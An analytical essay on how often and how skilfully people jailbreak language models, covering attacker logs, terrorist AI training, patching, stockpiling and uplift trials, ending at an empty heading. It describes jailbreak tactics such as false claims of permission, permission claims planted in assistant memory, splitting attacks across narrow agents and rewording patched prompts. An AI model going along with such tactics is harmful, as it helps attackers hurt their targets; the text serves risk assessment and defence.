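For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian gathered 2.2 million conversations to study what ordinary users write. They compared samples on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. The messages in jailbreak conversations were hardly more complex than those in normal ones, even in communities interested in jailbreaking. They conclude that human ingenuity sets a practical limit on jailbreaks, and warn that researchers could change that by publishing more sophisticated methods for laypeople to copy.

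The study's definition of a jailbreak weakens this conclusion. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's message and the reply as toxic. Somebody who swore at a chatbot and got sworn at in return would therefore count, but somebody who politely obtained instructions for a weapon would not. The study is reasonable evidence that most people who provoke a model do nothing elaborate, but it provides little evidence about the rare user who does.

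### What attackers type

Better evidence on real attackers comes from their own computers. AI coding assistants leave logs of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published an analysis of logs and other files from criminals and possible criminals. The files' owners had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

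Talos found that most of the time the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks. Some users claimed to own the target, while others said they were taking part in a security contest or a bug bounty, in which a company pays people who report flaws. Several split a risky task over different sessions. One saved the claim of permission in the assistant's long-term memory, so it applied to every later conversation. These are all among the least technical classes of jailbreak, and hardly anyone would need a library or a subscription to learn them.

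The attackers' other skills made a much larger difference. One person with little understanding of programming wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic and told the model it was for testing a home network. The model built the basic tool, then began to object when details of the target made the purpose clearer. By then the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions, but had to argue with the model again for every repair. Another user had an assistant try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. More capable operators got working attack platforms. One group divided its operation among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a task too narrow to look like an attack, and broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos saw little or no resistance from the models in that case.

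Models sometimes refused. One asked a user for written authorisation before testing a live website, and another refused to probe a messaging app for weaknesses. The second user switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The agent later copied a database with more than 1,300 users from one of its targets. A refusal may delay an attacker who knows about uncensored models only for as long as it takes to switch to one.

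These findings only partly agree with Saebo and colleagues' tests, in which false claims of permission hardly changed the behaviour of three of the five models. Talos's logs may come from older models. The attackers' requests also looked much like ordinary security work, so the models might have accepted many of them without any claim. In biology, where a request for help with a pathogen has fewer innocent explanations, a one-line claim is probably less likely to work, and an attacker needs someone else's jailbreak more.

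Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* describes logs from an intrusion in which attackers collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data from Mexican government systems. The attackers tried jailbreaks repeatedly and reworked their prompts, which suggests that a simple claim was not always enough to jailbreak the model.

Hughes and colleagues are more sceptical that any of this helps beginners much. They studied a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground, covering over 15 years. Low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation, and most of those who adopted AI used mainstream products. They also think that people overstate the role of jailbroken models as hacking teachers, because newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.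 These findings are compatible with Talos's cases, since a beginner can get a model to build a crude attack tool and still be better off with a script that somebody else has tested.

### Teaching in person

Prompting skill can also spread in person. For a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises the results. Former members said foreign operatives linked to Islamic State came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use AI. The trainers brought laptops, set up accounts and explained how to write prompts and jailbreaks. One session had about 30 to 50 participants.

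Both main factions then set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions to the unit or to a commander, who asked a chatbot and sent back the answer. When a model refused, the trained users tried to get round the restriction, asked the outside trainers for help or changed accounts. Interviewees said the answers had helped them make stronger explosives and attack with smaller units.

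A fighter who has never used a computer can benefit from a jailbreak if one person in his organisation knows how to use it. A threat model that rates each attacker's skill separately would miss this. Account bans also do less against a group with several subscriptions and outside support than against a lone beginner.

The study relies on what former members remember and chose to tell. It does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the same methods would get past the latest safeguards. The accounts of organised training are more convincing than any single claim about a better bomb because members of two rival factions described similar arrangements.

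### Who is missing from the evidence

Careless attackers are much more likely than careful ones to leave their logs where a security company can find them. Suppose that one attacker in ten uses sophisticated jailbreaks, and that these attackers are only a tenth as likely as the others to expose their logs. They would then make up about 1% of the attackers in a sample like Talos's. Talos describes about ten operations in detail, and a sample of that size would include no sophisticated jailbreakers about 90% of the time. The logs are therefore weak evidence that skilled attackers use simple methods.

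They are better evidence about unskilled attackers, who are most likely to make such mistakes. Even among these attackers, successes are overrepresented, because someone who gave up after one refusal would leave a short log and no attack for anyone to investigate.

Other sources have different gaps. Anthropic's study of banned accounts covers only people it caught, forum studies cover people who like to talk, and Juelich's interviews cover people who have left the group. Agreement between sources with different gaps is stronger evidence than more logs of the same kind. SecuriTricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) provides a little such agreement. It describes attacks on five software applications in which the attack code contained traces of the attackers' prompts, for instance in made-up passwords. In these traces, attackers present the work as security research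 or a contest, much like the users in Talos's logs. But this method would also miss an attacker who cleaned up the code.

### Patching against spread

A developer can find a public jailbreak as easily as a beginner can. What matters to the beginner is how long the text still works after it arrives:

time left for the beginner = working life of the text − time it takes to reach the beginner

In Shen and colleagues' data, jailbreaks reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on a forum or chat platform. If a jailbreak worked for 60 days after its first appearance, people who found it on a website would have 37 days to use it. A developer who blocked it within three weeks would usually prevent those people from using it at all. With daily retraining, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, a beginner would have almost no chance of succeeding with a copied jailbreak.

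The idea behind a jailbreak is harder to block than its text. After OpenAI's November 2023 update, GPT-3.5 refused even to add one and one when the sum came with a known jailbreak. It had apparently learned to recognise the jailbreak texts rather than the harmful requests. When Shen and colleagues used software to slightly change about 5% of the words, the average success rate rose back from 10.3% to 38.8%, and it usually took fewer than ten tries to find a version that worked better than the original. Such a patch stops people who can only paste a jailbreak, but someone who can reword it can carry on and may post the new version for the others.

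Developers can keep up with gradual rewording if they update their detectors often. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Nine months later, it missed 5.5% of jailbreaks, up from 0.2%. A detector retrained weekly on its own earlier judgments missed only about 0.3% over the whole period, while wrongly flagging one harmless prompt in a thousand. This worked because people mostly varied existing jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the detector.

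Another check is meant to catch new kinds of jailbreak. When a model gives a harmful answer, software replaces the harmful request in the user's message with ten others and counts how many kinds of harmful answer come back. If at least five kinds come back, the rest of the message is probably a universal jailbreak, whatever its wording. With both methods allowed to flag 1% of harmless prompts, this check missed 4.1% of the known jailbreaks and the retrained detector missed 0.2%, but the check caught some machine-made jailbreaks that the detector had missed.

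Both defences depend on the developer seeing the jailbreak in use. Someone who finds a jailbreak, tells nobody and rarely uses it gives the developer little to learn from.

### When an attacker gains by waiting

An attacker with a private jailbreak may prefer to save it for a more capable model. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* turns this choice into a simple calculation. A jailbreak's half-life, *h*, is the time after which it has an even chance of no longer working. The capability doubling time, τ, is how long it takes for models to become twice as capable. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can earn: a jailbreak worth $100 today would bring in $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. If using it today has a value of 1, the expected value of using it after Δ months is

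value of waiting = (1 + Δ/τ) · 2^(−Δ/*h*)

The first factor grows as models improve, and the second shrinks as the jailbreak becomes less likely to work. At any moment, a short further wait raises the first by a proportion of 1/(τ + Δ) per month and lowers the second by (ln 2)/*h* per month. The attacker does best by waiting until the two are equal, which gives

best delay = *h*/ln 2 − τ

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay sets τ at 4.3 months, based on measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, made by the evaluation organisation METR. Waiting is then better only if the half-life is longer than 4.3 × ln 2 months, or about three months.

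| Half-life | Best delay | Chance that it still works | Value compared with using it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Less than a day | Over 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 39% | 7.8 |

The last row uses the median lifetime of a secret software flaw, about five years according to the essay. Jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long, because an AI company can change its own system overnight, while a software flaw stays on millions of machines until their owners update them.

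There is very little evidence on the half-life of private jailbreaks, but Shen and colleagues' results allow a rough guess for public ones. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version, so nearly all of the decline came between the last two versions. A smooth decline of the same size over those eight months would have halved the rate every three months, which is almost exactly the point at which waiting becomes worthwhile.

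This exposes a weakness in the model, which treats better capabilities and better safeguards as separate, gradual changes, when they often arrive together in a new release. An attacker who waits for a more capable AI model therefore risks losing the jailbreak, because such a release is the update most likely to break it. The risk depends on the company. FAR.AI found a public jailbreak that worked unchanged on a new DeepSeek model, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models have withstood most old techniques.

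The result also depends on how the attacker's earnings grow. If they doubled each time capability doubled, instead of rising by a fixed amount, the value of waiting would be 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/*h*). The attacker should then use the jailbreak immediately if the half-life is under 4.3 months and wait forever if it is longer. Since nobody would wait forever, earnings cannot keep doubling this way for long. If earnings level off instead, because a somewhat better model adds nothing to a simple fraud, waiting is worth less than in the table.

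Someone planning a crime may also lose interest, run out of money or go to prison. If a jailbreak has a half-life of six months and its owner has an even chance of dropping out every six months, the plan as a whole has a half-life of three months, and there is no longer a reason to wait. Even without the risk of dropping out, the gain from waiting in the six-month row was only about 20%. Stockpiling therefore makes most sense for patient, well-funded organisations such as intelligence services. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but does not cite a known case.

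Finally, the calculation assumes that an attacker must choose a single time to use the jailbreak. If the attacker can make a few careful requests a month without the developer discovering the jailbreak, they can use it now and still have it when a better model arrives. The more a developer monitors and patches, the more likely each use is to lose the attacker the jailbreak, and the stronger the reason to hold it back. A well-defended model could therefore have few publicly known jailbreaks partly because people who have found others are saving them.

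A hidden stockpile of jailbreaks does not help beginners until its owner uses, sells or leaks it. A threat model of low-skilled attackers can mostly leave it out of the current estimate, but should allow for a sudden release that makes one organisation's private technique available to anyone within days.

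## How much a jailbroken model helps people of different training

An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards still has to act on its answers. Researchers use uplift studies to measure how much those answers help. They recruit people whose training they know and randomly assign each one to use either an AI model or baseline tools, usually just the internet. Everyone attempts the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and graders score the results by a rule fixed in advance. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the model and not from talent or motivation.

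Participants in these trials usually get a model with some or all of its safeguards removed. Developers want to know what would happen if the safeguards failed, and refusals would make a capable model look harmless. Anthropic gives this reason in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). The trials leave out the work of finding or obtaining a jailbreak, the accounts an attacker loses while doing so, the people who give up, and any harm the jailbreak does to the quality of the answers.

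### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

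Together, the tasks used harmless materials to model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with models either cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

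The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds about two times in three. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help.

People with models made more partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models. Among regular attenders, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of model users reached the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

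If the factor of 1.42 applied to the whole sequence, completion would rise from 6.6% to 9.4%, or about 28 more people per thousand. Those people might still be unable to make a virus on their own, because the trial provided the laboratory and materials and didn't require anyone to combine the steps into one project.

### Novices at a computer

Novices gained much more when the task needed no hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical training and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with or without models. The paper estimates a 4.16-fold gain from using models, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to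 6.87.

Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to a factor of 3.5 than 4.16. The 4.16 makes more sense as a ratio of odds, which compare successes with failures. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The gain is large either way, but novices with models still failed about four times in five.

On three of the four problem sets with an expert comparison, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so some novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answer.

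AISI's trends report, which also gave its jailbreak timings, describes a similar effect on written plans. Non-experts who used a model to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The resulting gain depends on the starting success rate, since this increase in odds would raise a 10% rate to 34% and a 50% rate to 82%.

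### People who already have a doctorate

Developers have published few trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it covered. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

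Anthropic has since tested people with more training. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
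|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But no one produced a complete protocol, and even the best attempt contained two critical failures. The improvement would therefore mainly help an attacker who could spot and repair the remaining mistakes. Small groups also make these averages unreliable. The biologists with Opus 4.6 did worse than the earlier group with the older Opus 4.5, possibly because they had to fit their 16 hours into three days instead of four.

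The biologists who used the model added little to the written result, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. They made about as many critical errors as the model did on its own.

A later exercise separated domain skill from prompting skill more clearly than any of these trials. For the September 2026 system card, Anthropic paired each of five biologists with doctorates with an expert in using AI models. Each pair planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

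Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This is plausible, but each team had someone skilled at prompting, no team worked without the model, and five teams are too few for a firm conclusion. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, recommends that Anthropic expand its evaluations with human participants and have independent groups assess the risk.

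Expertise still helped people notice when the model was wrong. In Anthropic's tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. In the April tests, several experts had said that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might arise because people miss mistakes outside their own field.

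### Hacking

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND study for AISI, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) assigned 157 people to attempt the same three simulated attacks. Half of the participants had AI and half did not. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds.

On the easiest attack, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. Of those who completed a challenge, AI users were 2.2 times as fast as non-users among novices and 1.4 times as fast among technical participants. Most of these effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI mainly helped them get started.

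These results went out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a programming assistant that can run commands itself. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck.

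That test included no novices, and nobody was defending the simulated networks. The man who wants to extort a hospital would also have to avoid detection and collect the money. Still, the technical steps in these challenges no longer required a person who understood them.

In a hacking contest, by contrast, more experienced teams seemed to gain the most from AI. Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Hack The Box says that beginners may lack the knowledge to direct the AI or check its output. But teams chose whether to use agents, so the difference may partly reflect which beginners chose to use them. RAND's random assignment avoids this problem, although its estimates are imprecise.

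Which group seems to gain more from AI also depends on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose AI raises novices' chance of success from 1% to 4% and experts' from 40% to 60%. Novices become four times as likely to succeed and experts one and a half times as likely, but AI adds three successes per hundred novices and twenty per hundred experts. A threat model needs the success rates themselves and the number of people in each tier.

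### Whether novices gain much

People who doubt that AI gives novices much help point to the physical work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that existing evaluations arguably miss the physical bottlenecks behind scepticism about AI-enabled bioweapons, and that answering the sceptics probably requires hands-on studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the skills needed for complex protocols one of the main barriers for novices. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to learn from text. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the model users became less convinced that AI was helping them between the second week and the eighth.

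Tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. Growing cells depends heavily on it, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed that task, far more than the researchers had expected. Model users struggled more with assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Better models could avoid these mistakes without teaching users any hands-on skills.

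Another explanation is that novices use the models badly. Some of Hong and colleagues' participants hardly used them at all, and 40% never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. If poor use were the main problem, heavier users should have done better. In the cell-growing task, their odds of success were 1.39 times as high for a given increase in use, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, too wide to show whether they did better. In AISI's own laboratory studies, novices could succeed at hard tasks with a model, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Neither comparison of heavier and lighter users was randomised. A determined person may ask more questions and also work harder, while someone who is stuck may ask more questions and still fail.

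Participants' training in using AI also differed. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course. Some of the biology novices in Zhang and colleagues' study already had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, and a few were expert red-teamers. The fourfold gain may therefore be too high for someone new to both biology and getting answers out of a model.

The age of the models matters most for anyone using these results now. Hong and colleagues' participants worked mainly with models from the first half of 2025. For hacking, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task a model could reliably complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, this length would have roughly tripled in the eight months between the August 2025 models that RAND's participants used and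 its retest. For biology, Anthropic says in a report quoted by WDBO that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer be certain of this for current models.

Novices probably gain a lot on written plans and computer-based problems. In the laboratory, the best estimate is that they gain modestly, but the models tested are now well over a year old, and no published trial of this size has tested newer ones. The laboratory result may stay accurate for longer than RAND's, because an AI agent can type commands for a novice but can't handle the cells.

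### Whether jailbreaking spoils the answers

Nearly all the biology trials left out one possible cost of a jailbreak: the model may give worse answers once an attacker has tricked it. Measuring this directly is difficult, because someone would have to judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed some models to refuse mathematics or biology. For another, they rewrote arithmetic problems so that they sounded dangerous, for example by counting bombs. They then used eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

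jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

The calculation counts only requests on which the jailbreak got an answer, so refusals don't affect it. If a model normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

The tax, meaning the share of its accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to 92% depending on the jailbreak. One version of Llama 3.1 normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. It lost 91% of that accuracy after an attack in which another AI model repeatedly rewrote the request, which would leave it solving about 8%. Retraining the model to undo its refusals barely reduced its accuracy. The tax had no clear connection to how often a jailbreak worked, and it was no lower for larger versions of Llama.

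In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a different pattern in newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bug bounties and professional red teams, to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to think. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the question in a code, and the stronger models were better at decoding it.

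Attackers can also choose a jailbreak that barely reduces the model's accuracy. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that AISI announced in February 2026, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. It got at least 92% of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers on the three models tested. AISI also found that the universal jailbreaks it discovered produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

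The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues tested only jailbreaks that fit the question into a fixed template or code. They left out attacks in which a second model rewrites the request, which had the highest jailbreak tax in the earlier study. These attacks may still make strong models' answers worse, because rewriting a question can remove important details.

Zhu and colleagues' method also assumes a fairly skilled attacker. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak on each set of questions. No single way of asking was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. A novice who doesn't know the right answers can't easily tell which of the ten is working.

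The loss was larger on questions that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the set that required the most and 12.0% on the set that required the least. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task with tools, the average loss was 40%. The loss may therefore be almost zero for an attacker who needs a fact, but could still be large for one who wants the model to run a whole project. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right for a well-resourced attacker, who can look for a jailbreak that avoids it.

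### Novices who first have to get past the safeguards

Threat models can easily go wrong by taking the gain that novices showed with an unguarded model and applying it to every novice with an account. Participants in those trials needed no prompting skill to get past safeguards, because the researchers had removed them. If people who fail to get past the safeguards fall back on the internet, the average gain is

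average gain = share who get past × (success with the jailbroken model − success with the internet)

The table uses success rates of 5% with the internet and 17% with an unguarded model, which are close to those in Zhang and colleagues' study. It then applies the average taxes that Zhu and colleagues measured. For simplicity, it gives both models the same 17% before the tax. The one-in-ten share is invented.

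| Situation | Share who get past | Tax | Average success | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, as in a trial | 100% | 0% | 17.0% | 12.0 |
| Working jailbreak from someone else, strong model | 100% | 7.7% | 15.7% | 10.7 |
| Working jailbreak from someone else, weaker model | 100% | 33.1% | 11.4% | 6.4 |
| Each novice has to find a jailbreak, strong model | 10% | 7.7% | 6.1% | 1.1 |

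A threat model that applied the gain in the first row to the people in the last row would overstate their gain about elevenfold. The two middle rows show that losing a third of the accuracy removes nearly half of the gain, because the attacker could have had the first 5% without the model.

A trial of a model without safeguards gives a fair estimate of how much the model helps novices who have a working packaged tool or paid service for jailbreaking it, but the estimate is far too high for novices who must jailbreak a well-defended model themselves. The estimate's accuracy can therefore change greatly from one month to the next, depending on whether someone has published a jailbreak.

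Multiplying the share of people who get past the safeguards by an average gain may understate the overall gain, because those who succeed are likely to be persistent and good at prompting, and may get more out of the model afterwards. If the successful tenth gained 20 points each instead of 10.7, the average gain across all novices would be 2 points, almost double the figure in the table.

Analysts also have to check which safeguards were on during a trial, or they will count the same obstacle twice. RAND left safeguards on, and half of its participants with AI met refusals. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages, so RAND's results already include some of the effort of getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues' participants also used guarded models, but 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed. Their questions came from scientific tests, and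 an openly harmful project on a better-defended model would probably meet far more resistance.

The same mistake is possible with experts. The biologists in Anthropic's trial used a version of the model without safeguards, so their results don't show whether they could have got the same help from the public product.

A trial could measure the gap directly by dividing people of each skill level into four groups: one with only the internet, one with an unguarded model, one with the ordinary guarded product, and one with the guarded product and a working jailbreak. Comparing the two guarded groups would show how much prompting skill matters, and comparing the jailbreak group with the unguarded group would show how much the jailbreak reduces the model's usefulness. None of the trials described here had all four groups. Such a trial would need more participants than Hong and colleagues had, unless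 it used a task that more people could finish.

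## Putting skill and spread into a risk estimate

To estimate the risk from a model, an analyst needs three numbers for each skill tier: how many people would try to do the harm, how likely each is to get a working jailbreak, and how much the jailbroken model would then raise their chance of success. Multiplying the three gives the extra successful attacks to expect from that tier. The analyst then weights each success by the damage it would do and adds up the tiers:

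extra harm = sum over all tiers of *N* × *A* × *G* × *H*

*N* is the number of people in the tier who would attempt the harm in a given period, usually a year, with or without the model. *A*, the access chance, is the share of them who get a working jailbreak by finding, copying or buying one. *G*, the gain, is a person's chance of success with the jailbroken model minus their chance with the baseline tools. *H* is the average harm from one success, measured in deaths, dollars or another unit, with the same unit used for every tier.

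### An invented example

All the numbers in this table are invented. It shows one year, first without a public jailbreak and then with a template that anyone can copy.

| Tier | People who try | Gain (percentage points) | Access, no public jailbreak | Extra successes | Access, public template | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.010 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Trained individuals | 50 | 1 | 5% | 0.025 | 60% | 0.30 |
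| Experts | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.040 | 80% | 0.08 |
| Total | 1,055 | | | 0.075 | | 0.88 |

Without a public jailbreak, the model adds 0.075 successful attacks a year, or about one every 13 years. The five experts account for more than half of that. The template raises the total nearly twelvefold, and novices then account for the largest share. The experts' contribution only doubles, because many of them could already get past the safeguards.

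A template rarely works for a whole year. If it works for one month in twelve, the total is

11/12 × 0.075 + 1/12 × 0.88 = 0.14

One bad month therefore nearly doubles the risk for the year. If the developer blocked the template within a day, the total would be about 0.077, almost the same as if nobody had published it.

This calculation assumes that attackers benefit in proportion to the time the template works. Someone who needs only a few answers could collect them in an afternoon and use them for the rest of the year, so the true figure could be much closer to 0.88. But someone who needs help at every stage of a six-month project would get less from a single month.

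The example also treats every success as equally harmful. If an expert's attack did ten times as much damage as anyone else's, experts would remain the largest part of the risk even with the public template (0.8 of 1.6, in units of one ordinary attack). An analyst who leaves out *H* could easily mistake novices, the most numerous group, for the largest source of risk.

### From red-team hours to annual risk

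The access chance is hard to measure because it depends on how long people keep trying. Clymer and colleagues address this by estimating how much longer a harmful project would take with safeguards in place, and then how many novices would give up because of the delay.

Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project. Each member of a red team works through the set in any order, and a grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This gives each tester a curve of requests answered against time spent. The developer adds time for account bans and extends the curves into a smooth trend.

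The specialists also estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with the time invested, both without the AI assistant and with an unguarded version of it. Safeguards stretch the second curve:

*p*(guarded) after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = *p*(unguarded) after *r*/*Q* days

Here *p* is the chance of success, *r* is the number of requests answered so far, *Q* is the number a novice makes per day when nothing blocks them, and *E*(*r*) is the total time spent getting past safeguards for those requests. A novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but later.

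Suppose a project needs 120 answers from a model and has no chance of success until it is finished. At two answers a day, it takes 60 days with an unguarded model. The last column below uses Righetti's persistence curve, on which half of would-be attackers drop out each time the time required doubles. The other numbers are invented.

| Work needed to get past the safeguards | Extra days | Total days | Attackers who last, compared with an unguarded model |
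|---|---|---|---|
| None: the novice copies a universal jailbreak | 0 | 60 | 100% |
| Ten days to find a universal jailbreak | 10 | 70 | 86% |
| Half a day for each answer | 60 | 120 | 50% |
| Three days for each answer | 360 | 420 | 14% |

Safeguards that add half a day of work to each answer deter far more people here than safeguards that take ten days to break permanently. For a long project, a developer may therefore gain more by making every request take more work than by making the first jailbreak harder to find.

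To get the annual risk, the developer averages the chance of success over the lengths of time that novices would persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success. Subtracting the same figure for a world without the assistant gives the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for that world uses the curve for the unguarded assistant, which must be a slip. Anyone who copied it would find that safeguarded assistants never add risk.)

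The method also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded model, however long each one takes. With very strong safeguards, the stretched curve can fall below the curve for people who have no assistant at all, as if novices would keep trying to get past the safeguards when they could go back to the internet. Taking the higher of the two curves at each point would fix this.

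Clymer and colleagues use these estimates in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim is that the assistant keeps risk below a set level. To support it, the developer argues that:

- helping novices along one particular route is the only way the assistant could push risk above that level;
- the tests err on the side of caution;
- the developer will improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing risk approach the limit;
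- the safeguards will stay in place.

Much of the evidence for these claims is expert judgement, including the choice of requests and many of the numbers in the model. The red-team curves are measurements, but the final estimate combines them with those judgements, so it can't be much more reliable than the judgements are.

Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, then used a simulation to check that it was short enough. In the simulation, novices start projects at different times, and a universal jailbreak suddenly appears after launch. Risk rises gradually because people in the middle of a project still have work to do. It takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer who reacts within one month is in time. The three months come from example settings, though, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach probably fails for harms an attacker can cause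 within days. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't inspire anyone to start a new project, which seems optimistic if it becomes famous.

Finally, the method covers only novices. Its red team is supposed to be more skilled than the average novice, so the estimate should, if anything, overstate the risk from them. An expert tier would need its own curves for success, persistence and getting past safeguards. If its red team were weaker than real experts, the model would look safer than it is.

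### What other estimates leave out

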